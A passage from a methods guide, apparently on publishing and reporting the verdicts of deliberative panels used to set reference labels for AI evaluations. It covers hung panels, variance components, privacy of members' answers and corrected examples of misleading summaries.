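| Members' private answers before and after discussion, grouped by panel | To estimate the member correlation and see whether the panels already differed on arrival |
| Hung panels and members who dropped out | To see whether the most divided panels are missing |
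| How the organisers assigned people to panels | To rule out differences between towns or recruitment dates |
| Who facilitated and presented to each panel | To judge whether the panels were independent and whether the interval covers a new facilitator |
| The briefing and the answers to members' questions | To repeat the procedure and find gaps that panels filled differently |
| Any model output that members saw | To judge whether it influenced the label |
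| Number of panels (*K*), members per panel (*m*), and which panels judged which questions | To tell a crossed design from a nested one |
| Variance components with degrees of freedom | To calculate intervals for other designs |
| The source of every assumed value | To replace it when better evidence appears |

Hung panels are easy to leave out because they have no verdict to enter. Sunstein and colleagues' analysis left out the 108 mock juries that did not agree on both verdicts. If juries are more likely to hang when opinion is divided, the remaining verdicts will make a question look more settled than it is. If three panels say yes, two say no and one hangs, "three of five panels said yes" is accurate only if the report also mentions the hung panel. Collecting panelists' private answers reduces the problem, because members of a hung panel can still give them.

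Reporting the variance components lets readers estimate the uncertainty for panels of a different size. Suppose the variance within panels in the 20-question evaluation is 1.8. With 12 members per panel, random selection of members contributes 1.8/12 = 0.15 to the pooled variance of 0.81, and differences between panels contribute the other 0.66. A reader planning panels of 24 can calculate a standard deviation of √(0.66 + 1.8/24) = 0.86, only slightly lower than the 0.90 for panels of 12, and may decide to hold more panels instead.

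Publishing individual answers can reveal who gave them, since a panel of ten may contain only one retired bank employee. Random codes for members and broad age bands are usually enough for the analyses described here. Some evaluators already release this kind of material. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used two annotators to label 120 episodes of AI agents at work and published the labels and the records of how disagreements were settled.

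### Three misleading reports and how to repair them

The statement "Reference score 6.9 (n = 48, 95% interval 6.5–7.3)" describes the four panels on the medication question but treats their 48 members as independent. With a variance of 1.8 within panels, their answers provide about as much information as those of 13 independent people. The corrected version is "6.9 (four panels of 12, 95% interval 5.5–8.3 from these panels alone)". The number of participants is still worth reporting, but not as the sample size.

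Suppose two panels of ten return verdicts of 6.5 and 6.0. The estimated variance that panels add is zero, but two verdicts cannot rule out even the largest standard deviation that the scale allows. It would therefore be overconfident to write, "The between-panel variance was zero, so the panels agreed. Reference score 6.25, 95% interval 5.7–6.8." A better report would be: "Two panels returned 6.5 and 6.0. The estimated variance added by panels was zero, but two panels are too few to show that it is small. Assuming a between-panel standard deviation of 0.9, the average verdict probably lies between 5.0 and 7.5."

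The summary "Verdict: the assistant should alert the daughter" could describe five panels that cast 10, 4, 9, 3 and 11 yes votes out of 12, or five panels that were all nearly unanimous. A better version gives the split between panels and within each panel: "Three of five panels had a majority for alerting the daughter. The yes votes were 10, 4, 9, 3 and 11 out of 12."

A benchmark that needs a single category for each item can include a category for disagreement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how medical panels do this. Members rate each procedure from 1 to 9, and a median of 7 or more normally makes it "appropriate". But if the ratings meet a set definition of disagreement, the procedure counts as "uncertain" whatever the median. Evaluators could apply a similar rule to disagreement between panels, provided they set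 the rule in advance and still publish the votes.
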